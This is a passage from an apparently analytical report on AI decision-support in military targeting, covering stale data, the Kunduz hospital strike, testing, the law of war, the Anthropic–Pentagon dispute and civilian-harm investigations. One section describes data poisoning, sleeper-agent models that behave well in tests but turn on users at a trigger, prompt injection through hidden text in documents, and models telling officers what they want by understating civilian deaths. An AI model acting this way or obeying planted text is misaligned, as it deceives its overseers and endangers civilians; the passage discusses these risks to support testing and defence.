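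| Shared map | Still shows the last reported positions | A paper map and regular voice reports |
| Route planner | Still gives a route, but misses new damage | Reports from drivers and scouts |
| Target ranking | Still ranks targets that may have moved | A fresh sighting before any strike |
| No-strike list | A stored copy works but lacks later additions | A dated copy and a voice channel for checking it |
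| Language model | A remote one stops; a local one keeps writing from old reports | People who can write an order themselves |

A reported position goes out of date quickly. If a launcher can drive at 20 kilometres an hour, 15 minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. Doubling the time to 30 minutes quadruples the search area to about 314 square kilometres, though roads and terrain will usually make it smaller. The screen may still show the launcher with 95 percent confidence, but that score applies to the original picture, not to the chance that the launcher is still there.

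The same thing can happen on a working network. If reports take ten minutes to reach the map and the enemy crosses a river in five, the map will still show the enemy on the bank it left after it has crossed.

### The Kunduz hospital attack

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship fired 211 rounds at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted at least 30 dead, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) reported 42. The hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list for almost a year. The inquiry shows in detail how people lost access to information they needed and carried on without it, though it describes no use of AI.

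The Taliban had seized Kunduz on 28 September. US Special Forces went in with Afghan troops on a plan meant to cover 24 hours, and were still fighting there days later with little rest. No specific plan covered the night of the strike. On the evening of 2 October, the aircraft protecting them ran out of ammunition, so the gunship took off 69 minutes early. Its crew had not been briefed and lacked no-strike data for the city, both on paper and in the aircraft's systems.

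A headquarters emailed the hospital's location to the crew, but a communications system on the aircraft failed and the email never arrived. Nobody at the headquarters checked whether it had arrived or tried to send the location another way. The crew could still use a radio and made five voice reports during the mission.

Afghan troops were planning to raid an intelligence service building, and the American ground commander had a controller radio its coordinates to the gunship. The gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a ground threat, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates seemed to lead to an empty field. About 300 metres away, the crew found a large compound, which was the hospital, and asked whether it was the target. The controller said yes, although neither the controller nor the ground commander could see it and both were relying on the Afghans' description.

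When the gunship moved back over the city, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again and found the real target. The operator wanted the crew to be "100% sure" before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator replied "Copy" but told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field. The crew then asked for a fuller description and was told the target had an arched gate on the north side, which seemed to match the hospital. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said that the crew "remained fixated on the physical description" (*Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

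The Afghan convoy was nine kilometres from the target and not under fire, but the ground commander thought it was being shot at near the target. The commander had judged its position partly from a display and partly from the sound of gunfire. An annex to the inquiry describes vehicle symbols in use that night as "possibly legacy", so an old position on a screen may have contributed to the mistake.

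Less than a minute before firing, the gunship's crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which didn't acknowledge them or notice that they were on the no-strike list. The gunship fired from 02:08 to 02:38. Hospital staff began calling US officials at about 02:19, but their warnings had to pass through several headquarters before anyone stopped the attack.

The missing list was only one cause. The crew had watched the compound for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act, so the rules of engagement should have prevented the strike even if the building had been the intended target. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the strike to human errors made worse by failures of process and equipment.

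Kunduz also complicates the argument against shared screens. The special operations headquarters thought the Afghans were heading for a prison in another part of the city, and had a drone watching the prison. The annex argues that if any other headquarters had seen the gunship's video, somebody there could probably have recognised the hospital. It also faults every level of command for having no drill to follow when systems failed. Campbell approved only some of the inquiry's general findings, probably not this one, but he did recommend written backup plans, each naming a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication. According to the Press Herald, the military also began requiring crews to have no-strike data loaded before take-off.

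### Deciding in advance when to leave the routine

An order can state what subordinates may do if they lose contact. For example, a captain who hears nothing for 30 minutes might be free to change the route, withdraw or defend the company, but not to request a planned strike on a building without checking a current no-strike list. The wording has to be simple. Campbell approved the finding that the ground commander at Kunduz had been unsure which authority applied that night. CSET recommends that commanders also set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support software, and prepare those forces to adjust its settings as conditions change.

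Software permissions can limit interference without hiding information. Culbreth wants them to match the level of control the Army intends. For instance, a brigade could watch a company's video but would have to send orders through the battalion between them. Cease-fire orders should be an exception, since relayed warnings took too long at Kunduz and in the carrier group in 2024.

Tired people under fire may not notice that a routine has stopped working, so a force needs triggers that are easy to see. Possible triggers include a no-strike list missing at take-off, an important message that nobody has acknowledged, coordinates that don't match the target's description, and a mission that has outlasted its plan. All four were present at Kunduz before the first shot. Each trigger should pause only the work affected by the problem. If a missing no-strike list also stopped ambulances and supply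 trucks, units would soon learn to ignore the trigger.

Displaying the age of data helps only if users know how old is too old. A simple limit is the position error a user can tolerate divided by the object's speed. With a tolerance of 500 metres, a vehicle's position expires after 90 seconds at 20 kilometres an hour, and a walking soldier's after seven and a half minutes at 4 kilometres an hour. Information about who is inside a building also expires, even though the building doesn't move. Systems should measure age from when someone observed the object, not from when the report reached the server, or a late report will look fresh.

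People who override the software need protection, and so do people who question a decision. The sensor operator at Kunduz had the right information and raised a doubt that never reached the ground commander. A better rule would pause the shot until the person authorising it had heard and answered the doubt. Commanders should judge an override by what the person knew at the time, even if it turns out to be wrong. They should also have the software record acceptances in as much detail as overrides. Otherwise an officer who accepts a bad recommendation leaves less evidence than one who rejects a good one.

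People who override should have stronger protection when they hold fire than when they fire. The Kunduz crew in effect overrode correct coordinates in favour of a vague description, and a general right to override would have protected them in that mistake. Holding fire can also lead to deaths when troops are under attack, so anyone who pauses a strike should have to say at once what would resolve the doubt.

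### Practice and loss of skill

A captain can't improvise without knowing how to do the work. *The Science and Art of Command* (From the Green Notebook, 2022) quotes the Army manual, which says a unit's ability to use mission command "relates directly to the competence of its Soldiers." That competence might fade if software does the planning every day.

There is little evidence from headquarters that relying on AI erodes planners' skills. Wilcox and Metcalf write that planners who depend on AI will lose some of their ability to think critically and creatively, but their wargames were too short to measure a gradual loss. Laboratory research has found that people cope worse when heavy automation fails, but they may have lost track of events rather than lost skill. Practice would help with lost skill, but people who lose track of events need a more active part in the work.

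A force could measure the loss of manual skill by having a staff prepare a resupply order by hand before adopting the software and again a year later. Suppose the first order takes 60 minutes and contains two errors, and the second takes 95 minutes and contains five. This would suggest a loss of skill if a similar staff that kept working by hand showed no decline. The force would also have to check who had left, because their replacements may never have learned the manual method, and retesting only the people who stayed would miss that.

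Wilcox and Metcalf recommend making AI models fail in training so that planners see their limits. Manual drills should also last long enough for stored data to go out of date, and 20 minutes might be too short. Units should drill with only the equipment they would have in combat. The ground force at Kunduz, for example, didn't have enough batteries to run all of its communications equipment.

Manual drills take time away from learning the software, so a force can't practise everything. It makes sense to start with tasks that can't wait for the network to return and where mistakes can kill people, such as calling for artillery, reporting friendly positions, evacuating the wounded and checking whether a building is protected.

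## Testing tools, authorising their use and setting legal limits

Manual drills prepare a unit to work when its software fails. The commander should learn from tests before adoption how often the software is likely to fail and in what conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to put new AI models into use within a month of their release, while officials, judges and the companies that build the models disagreed about who should limit their use.

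### Tests in the conditions of use

A test has to start from a task more specific than "find military vehicles". For example, testers can measure whether a detector finds at least 80 percent of rocket launchers in drone video of towns and wrongly flags no more than one civilian vehicle in a thousand. The force should set those limits before the test, because a team that has spent a year on the software will be tempted to accept any result.

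An average score can hide the conditions in which a tool does worst. Suppose, as an illustration, that testers run a detector on 1,000 pictures of vehicles:

| Conditions | Pictures | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear weather | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| Town, clear weather | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Town, rain or snow | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 921 | 92% |

The overall score would badly mislead a unit fighting in a snowy town. Even the 50 percent is uncertain, because with so few pictures the true rate could be between about 37 and 63 percent. Testers should therefore report the results for each condition separately, with the number of trials.

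Showing that a tool rarely makes mistakes takes many trials. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Three hundred frames of the same parked tank are closer to one independent trial. Running 300 trials for every combination of four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night takes 7,200 trials. A tool with a 1 percent error rate would still make about ten mistakes a day if it processed 1,000 targets a day.

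Testing a tool by itself doesn't show which of its mistakes users will catch. Testers can give the same cases to analysts alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software, at the pace and time of night they would really work. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people using the software did worse than the software alone, which separate tests of each would not have revealed. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) want independent centres to run such trials, measure how closely operators check outputs at wartime speed, and compare software with human analysts on classified data from real operations. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety.

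Planning tools are harder to score because a problem can have several good answers. Besides the checks described earlier, testers should try the plans against an opponent who reacts. They should also give the tool each problem with and without a deadline and in different wordings, and run every version several times.

An update might raise the detector's overall score from 92 to 94 percent and still make it worse at night, so the force should rerun the full set of tests after every update. New instructions or a new data feed can change a tool's behaviour as much as a new model can. The force should also keep some of the tests secret from the vendor, who may otherwise train the model on them. The ICRC notes that some systems can keep updating while in use, in which case nobody has tested the version that is running.

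### Deception and tampering

An enemy will try to make the tool fail. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe three forms of attack in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. Researchers have seen all three in experiments with advanced models, but the memo cites no wartime case.

- Data poisoning: an adversary corrupts the training data, so that the model learns subtle errors. For example, someone could publish thousands of pictures of launchers labelled as lorries and wait for a vendor to collect them.
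- Manipulated inputs: an adversary feeds the system false data during operations, such as a fake radar signal.
- Sleeper agents: someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but turns against its users when it meets a particular trigger. It might then select allied forces as targets.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a form of manipulated input in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. A captured supply list might contain a line in white type telling the model to leave one depot out of its summary. A red team can test for this by planting such lines in realistic documents and counting how often the model follows them.

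Sleeper agents are much harder to find, because testers would have to happen to try the trigger. Research suggests the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including attempts by red teams to expose it. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model. The force also needs a record of who supplied the model and its data, and should not let the model send anything to a weapon without a separate check.

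Models can also learn the wrong goal without enemy interference. If developers reward a model for confirmed targets, it may learn to favour low-value ones that are easy to confirm. A model may also give officers the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian deaths. Testers can check for this by submitting the same strike twice, once with a note that the commander is keen to approve it, and checking that the two collateral damage estimates match.

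### Why general language models are hard to certify

Older military systems did one task and stayed the same for years, so testers could examine them once and approve them for a long time. A language model does many tasks, and its developer may replace it within months. Testers can learn little about how well it ranks targets from how well it summarises reports.

Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better. But the spread between models matters as much as the rates themselves, because a force can't use one model's error rate to predict another's.

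Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa told the September hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce substantially different outputs. A tool that handles one case correctly may therefore fail on a nearly identical one, contrary to a common assumption in testing. The ICRC says that machine learning systems can fail in ways testers can't anticipate, and that a deceptive enemy can quickly make the training data obsolete.

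A force can approve a specific use of an AI model instead of the model as a whole. For example, it might approve a particular version for drafting English summaries of maintenance reports from a fixed set of documents, with a named person checking each summary. Testers can cover that use in a few weeks. The approval doesn't apply if an officer pastes in a list of suspected militants and asks which are the most dangerous. Software can enforce part of this limit by restricting which data the tool can open, but users can still type anything into a chat window.

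### The 30-day rule

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy requires the military to deploy the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War (2026) also gave its components 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that each had 30 days to propose at least three AI projects. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a statute imposes them. On 5 June a presidential memorandum repeated the one-month target for new models.

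Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended the strategy by saying that the department had historically not used AI to its full potential. There is a good case for hurrying. Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer may have replaced the version reviewers examined. Waiting is also risky because staff keep using an older model in the meantime. The Army War College team that nearly lost its wargame in July 2025 was relying on GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old.

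The main argument against the rule is that the Pentagon can't test models properly in a month. Running the 7,200 trials in the earlier illustration would take 240 trials a day for 30 days, and that covers only one task and one model. In May the number of approved vendors of frontier models on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. The Pentagon has also lost testers. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to the office. Kane and Chaudhry write that, as a result, the department relies on tests that the vendors supply.

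They also argue that haste could slow adoption, since operators avoid tools they don't trust. That may happen in some units, but the automation bias experiments suggest that others would trust an untested tool too readily, which is more dangerous and harder to notice.

Kane and Chaudhry propose separating two checks that people often confuse: a security review, to establish whether the software would endanger the network it runs on, and a capability test, to establish whether it does what the vendor claims and how it fails. They would speed up the security review by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the software continuously, but would not allow a model into a targeting cell until it had passed the capability test. This seems better than setting one deadline for all software. Thirty days may be ample for a tool that drafts routine letters, because people can find and correct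 its errors, but the approval date for a tool that nominates targets should depend on its test results.

The June memorandum called for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts. It also made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four main aims, but named no office to provide it and set aside no money for it. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so by August there was little public evidence that the faster process had produced working tools.

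### The law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whether or not the staff used AI to plan it. The example of the rocket launcher at the edge of a village can illustrate the three duties that matter most here.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Software can detect a shape that resembles a launcher, but someone has to decide whether it is a lawful target at that moment. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A program might forecast three civilian deaths, but no calculation can settle whether destroying the launcher justifies those deaths. Precaution means taking all feasible steps to avoid harming civilians, such as checking a second source, choosing a smaller weapon or waiting until a nearby market closes.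 Attackers must also call off the strike if they learn that the target is civilian.

The ICRC says people must make these legal judgements, because the law places the obligations on people and holds them responsible. They may use software to inform a decision, but relying on a single output to decide that something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources. The ICRC therefore wants users to have enough time to think and to be able to understand an output, challenge it and compare it with another source. It is most cautious about tools that predict events or recommend actions.

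Supporters of decision-support tools reply that the duty of precaution is a reason to use them. A program can search far more records than a legal adviser can, and may find the one that identifies a building as a clinic. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may help in this way. The two views conflict only when a force uses the time saved to approve more strikes instead of checking each one more carefully.

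Blanchard and Bruun at SIPRI see the main legal problem with autonomous weapons as whether users can foresee and control what the weapon will do. With decision support, the concern is that users rely on the software for judgements the law expects them to make themselves. A commander remains responsible in both cases. But an officer who reasonably believed a wrong output may lack the knowledge or intent required for a criminal conviction, and the ICRC warns that decision-support systems may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible.

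States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether each new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. This requirement less clearly covers software that only makes recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a means or method of warfare and require the review.

### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

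The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the department last revised it in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

Suppose a force uses the same image recognition model in a drone that attacks the vehicles it recognises and in a program that lists vehicles for an analyst. The directive covers the drone but not the program, even if the analyst spends 20 seconds on each vehicle and approves nearly all of them.

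Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to the mistaken assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. In their view, such software narrows the choices before a person sees them. Besides the reviews and the named, accountable officer mentioned earlier, they want the directive to require logs and readable records of a model's reasoning. Buyers would also have to insist that those records be faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually led to the output.

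There is a reason to regulate weapons and decision-support software differently, since a person can still catch the software's mistakes. Extending weapons rules to every map and spreadsheet in a headquarters would also delay harmless software. A narrower rule could cover only tools that nominate or rank targets, or estimate civilian harm, whatever the vendor calls them.

### Congress, NATO and the United Nations

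Congress has already ordered some of the missing testing. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provided for a place to try out AI systems, a body to assign responsibility for overseeing them, and a team to write a standard framework for assessing models. Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had set up none of the three, although every deadline had passed. The act also directed the Pentagon to establish an AI institute at a university, more for research and training than for routine tests.

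The Senate and House bills on human control, described earlier, would add legal duties to what is now mostly department policy. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles aren't limited to weapons, so they also cover decision support, but they set no limits on error rates and no minimum review times.

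The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in Resolution 79/239 of December 2024. Outside the UN, a US-led political declaration from 2023 and a series of international summits have done the same. None of these broader texts is binding.

Blanchard and Bruun, writing for SIPRI, set out three options for governments: adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process for it, or having no special process. They don't choose among them, because the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of the three and the outcome will depend on political will. They ask states to consider whether they need a separate process, and to draw on what the weapons talks have already worked out about human oversight. Adding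 decision support to the existing talks would make use of that expertise, but delegations that already can't agree about weapons would then have to negotiate a second, broader subject.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic let the US military use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but its contracts did not include mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that mass surveillance would threaten Americans' liberties even where it was legal, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but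 that current models weren't reliable enough to control them.

The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports. So the dispute was largely about who should decide which uses to allow. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position. Thayer argues that if a company keeps control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on, commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with it.

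Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might also depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as taking people out of the loop entirely, which leaves it unclear whether the term covers a weapon whose supervisor can veto its shots. Anthropic said the Pentagon's compromise wording would have let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

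Neither exclusion would have prevented Claude's use in Maven, because people formally approved the targets. Like Directive 3000.09, Anthropic's terms restricted the weapon itself but allowed decision support.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded agreement by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. In early March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

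Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers against it. A judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and in late August the court ruled against the ban (Deutscher, *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*, 2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other order by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

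Kane and Chaudhry see problems in letting a company make such policy decisions, but they also argue that the Pentagon weakens its claim to be the sole judge of proper use when it can't test what it buys. The June memorandum went further and ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the department uses their technology. The order rewards vendors for setting fewer limits, whatever the quality of their models.

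Removing Claude took longer than planned. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a hurried migration in September. According to a Korean summary by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude but had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had not affected operations. Palantir builds Maven, so it has an interest in saying this. Outsiders could judge the claim better if the Pentagon published tests of the old and new models on the same tasks.

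On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon's order remained in force.

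## Investigating accidents and reading the record

Tests before adoption can show how a tool is likely to fail. After a strike kills the wrong people, an investigator has to establish whether the tool failed and whether people would have acted differently without it. Software can be involved in an accident without causing it, for instance when a detector correctly marks a van and an officer wrongly decides it is a threat.

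### What an investigator needs

Suppose a missile destroys a garage that Maven had marked as a rocket store, and rescuers find only cars. The investigator should first find out what each person's screen showed at each moment, because a warning on a server is no use if the operator's display hid it. The Vincennes investigators got much of this information from Aegis's recordings.

The investigator also needs the model's version and settings, including the minimum confidence score for marking anything. With a saved copy of the model, engineers can run the same images through it again. If the copy repeats the mistake, every headquarters using that version needs a warning. A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same input, so the investigator also needs its original output.

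The data behind the recommendation show whether the model misread good data or correctly read outdated data. For the garage, they would include every image and intercepted call, with its source and observation time. A log of the operator's actions shows which items they opened, how long they looked, and whether they changed the label or the location. If the operator typed in the coordinates of the building next door, retraining the model won't prevent another accident of that kind.

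Investigators have the most trouble establishing what would have happened without the tool. They can give the original evidence to analysts who don't know how the strike ended, and show the software's mark to only half of them. Suppose 14 of 20 analysts recommend a strike when they see the mark, and 6 of 20 do so without it. The mark then probably changed the answer of about 8 of the 14, assuming it led no one to decide against a strike. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 68 percentage points.

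This trial also starts with analysts already looking at the garage, but perhaps nobody would have looked at it without Maven. The investigator therefore has to ask both whether people would have found the target without Maven and whether they would have misjudged it.

Published accounts of strikes that may have involved AI usually cover what people did, often based on interviews. They normally omit the model version, the screen logs and any trial without the tool.

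### A strike in Iraq with no record of AI use

In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. It was part of a wave of more than 85 strikes that Maven helped plan, according to Central Command's chief technology officer at the time. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

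Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports the military's answers when Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and The Independent asked about AI. A military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had described. The second answer undermines the first, since a review can't rule out AI if nobody recorded where it was used. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target.

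Even if Maven did find the car, the car may have been a valid target. The mistake would then have been failing to notice or allow for a person beside it, which is part of estimating collateral damage.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has already created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. As a partial remedy, the Pentagon could copy that label and the model's version into the file on each strike. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting. Whether such files exist would be a good question to add if it isn't already there.

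### The strike near Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special operations troops raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, US aircraft fired on a van nearby, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maiming Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who said the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

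NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the strike from a redacted military review that NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach an intersection. They did not respond as it turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver had only two or three seconds to react. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that the men were a threat because they ignored the warning. A pilot had taken a second explosion as a sign of weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded.

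If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people made the fatal judgement that it was hostile. The detection may still have mattered, because without it the van might have driven past unnoticed, or come so close to the troops that they had even less time to judge it. An investigator would want to know exactly when Maven flagged the van, since a flag two minutes before the warning shots might have left time for a clearer warning. NPR's account of the review mentions no detection software, so the public timeline doesn't include the flag.

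The reviewers did not contact Barakat, and they treated missing metadata, the embedded record of a picture's time and place, as a weakness in photographs from outside sources. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars researcher, points out that social media and messaging services strip this information automatically. Airwars found no request for metadata in 93 earlier military enquiries about other strikes. Central Command told NPR (2024) that a second review was "nearing the end", but Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

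Several websites now repeat the claim about Maven without adding independent evidence. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents, cites only Shabibi's article, which relies on Manson. The entry also names Palantir as the developer, but the version of the article on Airwars' site, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), attributes Maven's detection algorithms to several contractors.

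### Secrecy and delay

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew that snow halves a detector's accuracy would move when it snowed. But disclosing that a strike used AI, or that its target data were two years old, would help an enemy much less.

Kraus writes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. NPR obtained the Barisha review through such a request, but a reporter who asked for Maven's records of the same night would probably get nothing.

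Delay destroys evidence as well as postponing its release. Witnesses' memories become unreliable, as the Vincennes crew's memories of the airliner's altitude did. An AI developer may also replace a model within months. The first public account of Maven's role in the Barisha strike came seven years after the strike, and by then engineers might have had no working copy of the 2019 model to test. A force could prevent this by automatically saving the logs and a copy of the model whenever someone reports civilian harm.

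Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had nearly finished its inquiry into the Minab school strike months earlier and was holding it until after the November elections. If out-of-date maps were the cause, as preliminary findings suggest, other units may keep making the same mistake while the Pentagon withholds the report. The Pentagon has also lost some of its capacity to learn from such cases. The DoW Inspector General (2026), its internal watchdog, found that officials had ended funding for the data platform on civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on the issue.

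### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi's analysis, which The Intercept and Airwars published on 18 November 2026, looks at many strikes in one country. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compares the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row is calculated from them:

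| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

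The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small, at about 9 strikes in the first period and just over 30 in the second. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in four.

The counts depend on which allegations an analyst includes. Shabibi's figures for the two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* covers the campaign since 2007 but gives a minimum of only 91. It counts reports that Airwars rated as fair or that US forces confirmed, so Shabibi's figures probably include some weaker allegations. The military's own count is five deaths.

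Several other things changed at about the same time:

- Strike rules: in late March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", according to The War Horse. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed.
- Approval: Semafor reports that the Pentagon moved authority away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes.
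- Somali politics: a new president took office in early 2017 and gave the Pentagon a "blank check" on strikes, an anonymous adviser told The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. US Africa Command says it coordinates strikes with the Somali government.
- Contractors: the military began using private contractors more extensively.

The new rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules, while the "after" period includes only strikes under the new rules. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International had already blamed the looser rules for mistaken identifications and that Africa Command rejected those findings. The troops in Somalia also disconnected Maven at first, so it can't have influenced strikes during that time.

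The comparison can't show whether Maven caused any of the additional deaths or prevented others. Shabibi acknowledges the other changes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no figures.

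A better study would identify which strikes used Maven and compare them with other strikes carried out in the same months under the same rules. It would also need to account for the type of target, since commanders might use Maven mostly for difficult targets.

Even the simple comparison would be harder to repeat for recent years. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

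### The accidents compared

"No AI" below means that no machine-learning software is known to have played a part. The evidence ratings are judgements. The attack on the Stark is left out because automation had no known part in the Iraqi pilot's mistake.

| Accident | What was automated | What failed | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 (no AI) | Tracking and displays | The query device picked up another aircraft's code | Misreported the airliner's altitude and fired | Strong: inquiry with system recordings |
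| Black Hawks, Iraq, 1994 (no AI) | Radar displays and electronic identification | The helicopters' symbol vanished; some queries got no reply | Mistook the helicopters for Hinds and fired | Strong: several inquiries, though the missing replies remain unexplained |
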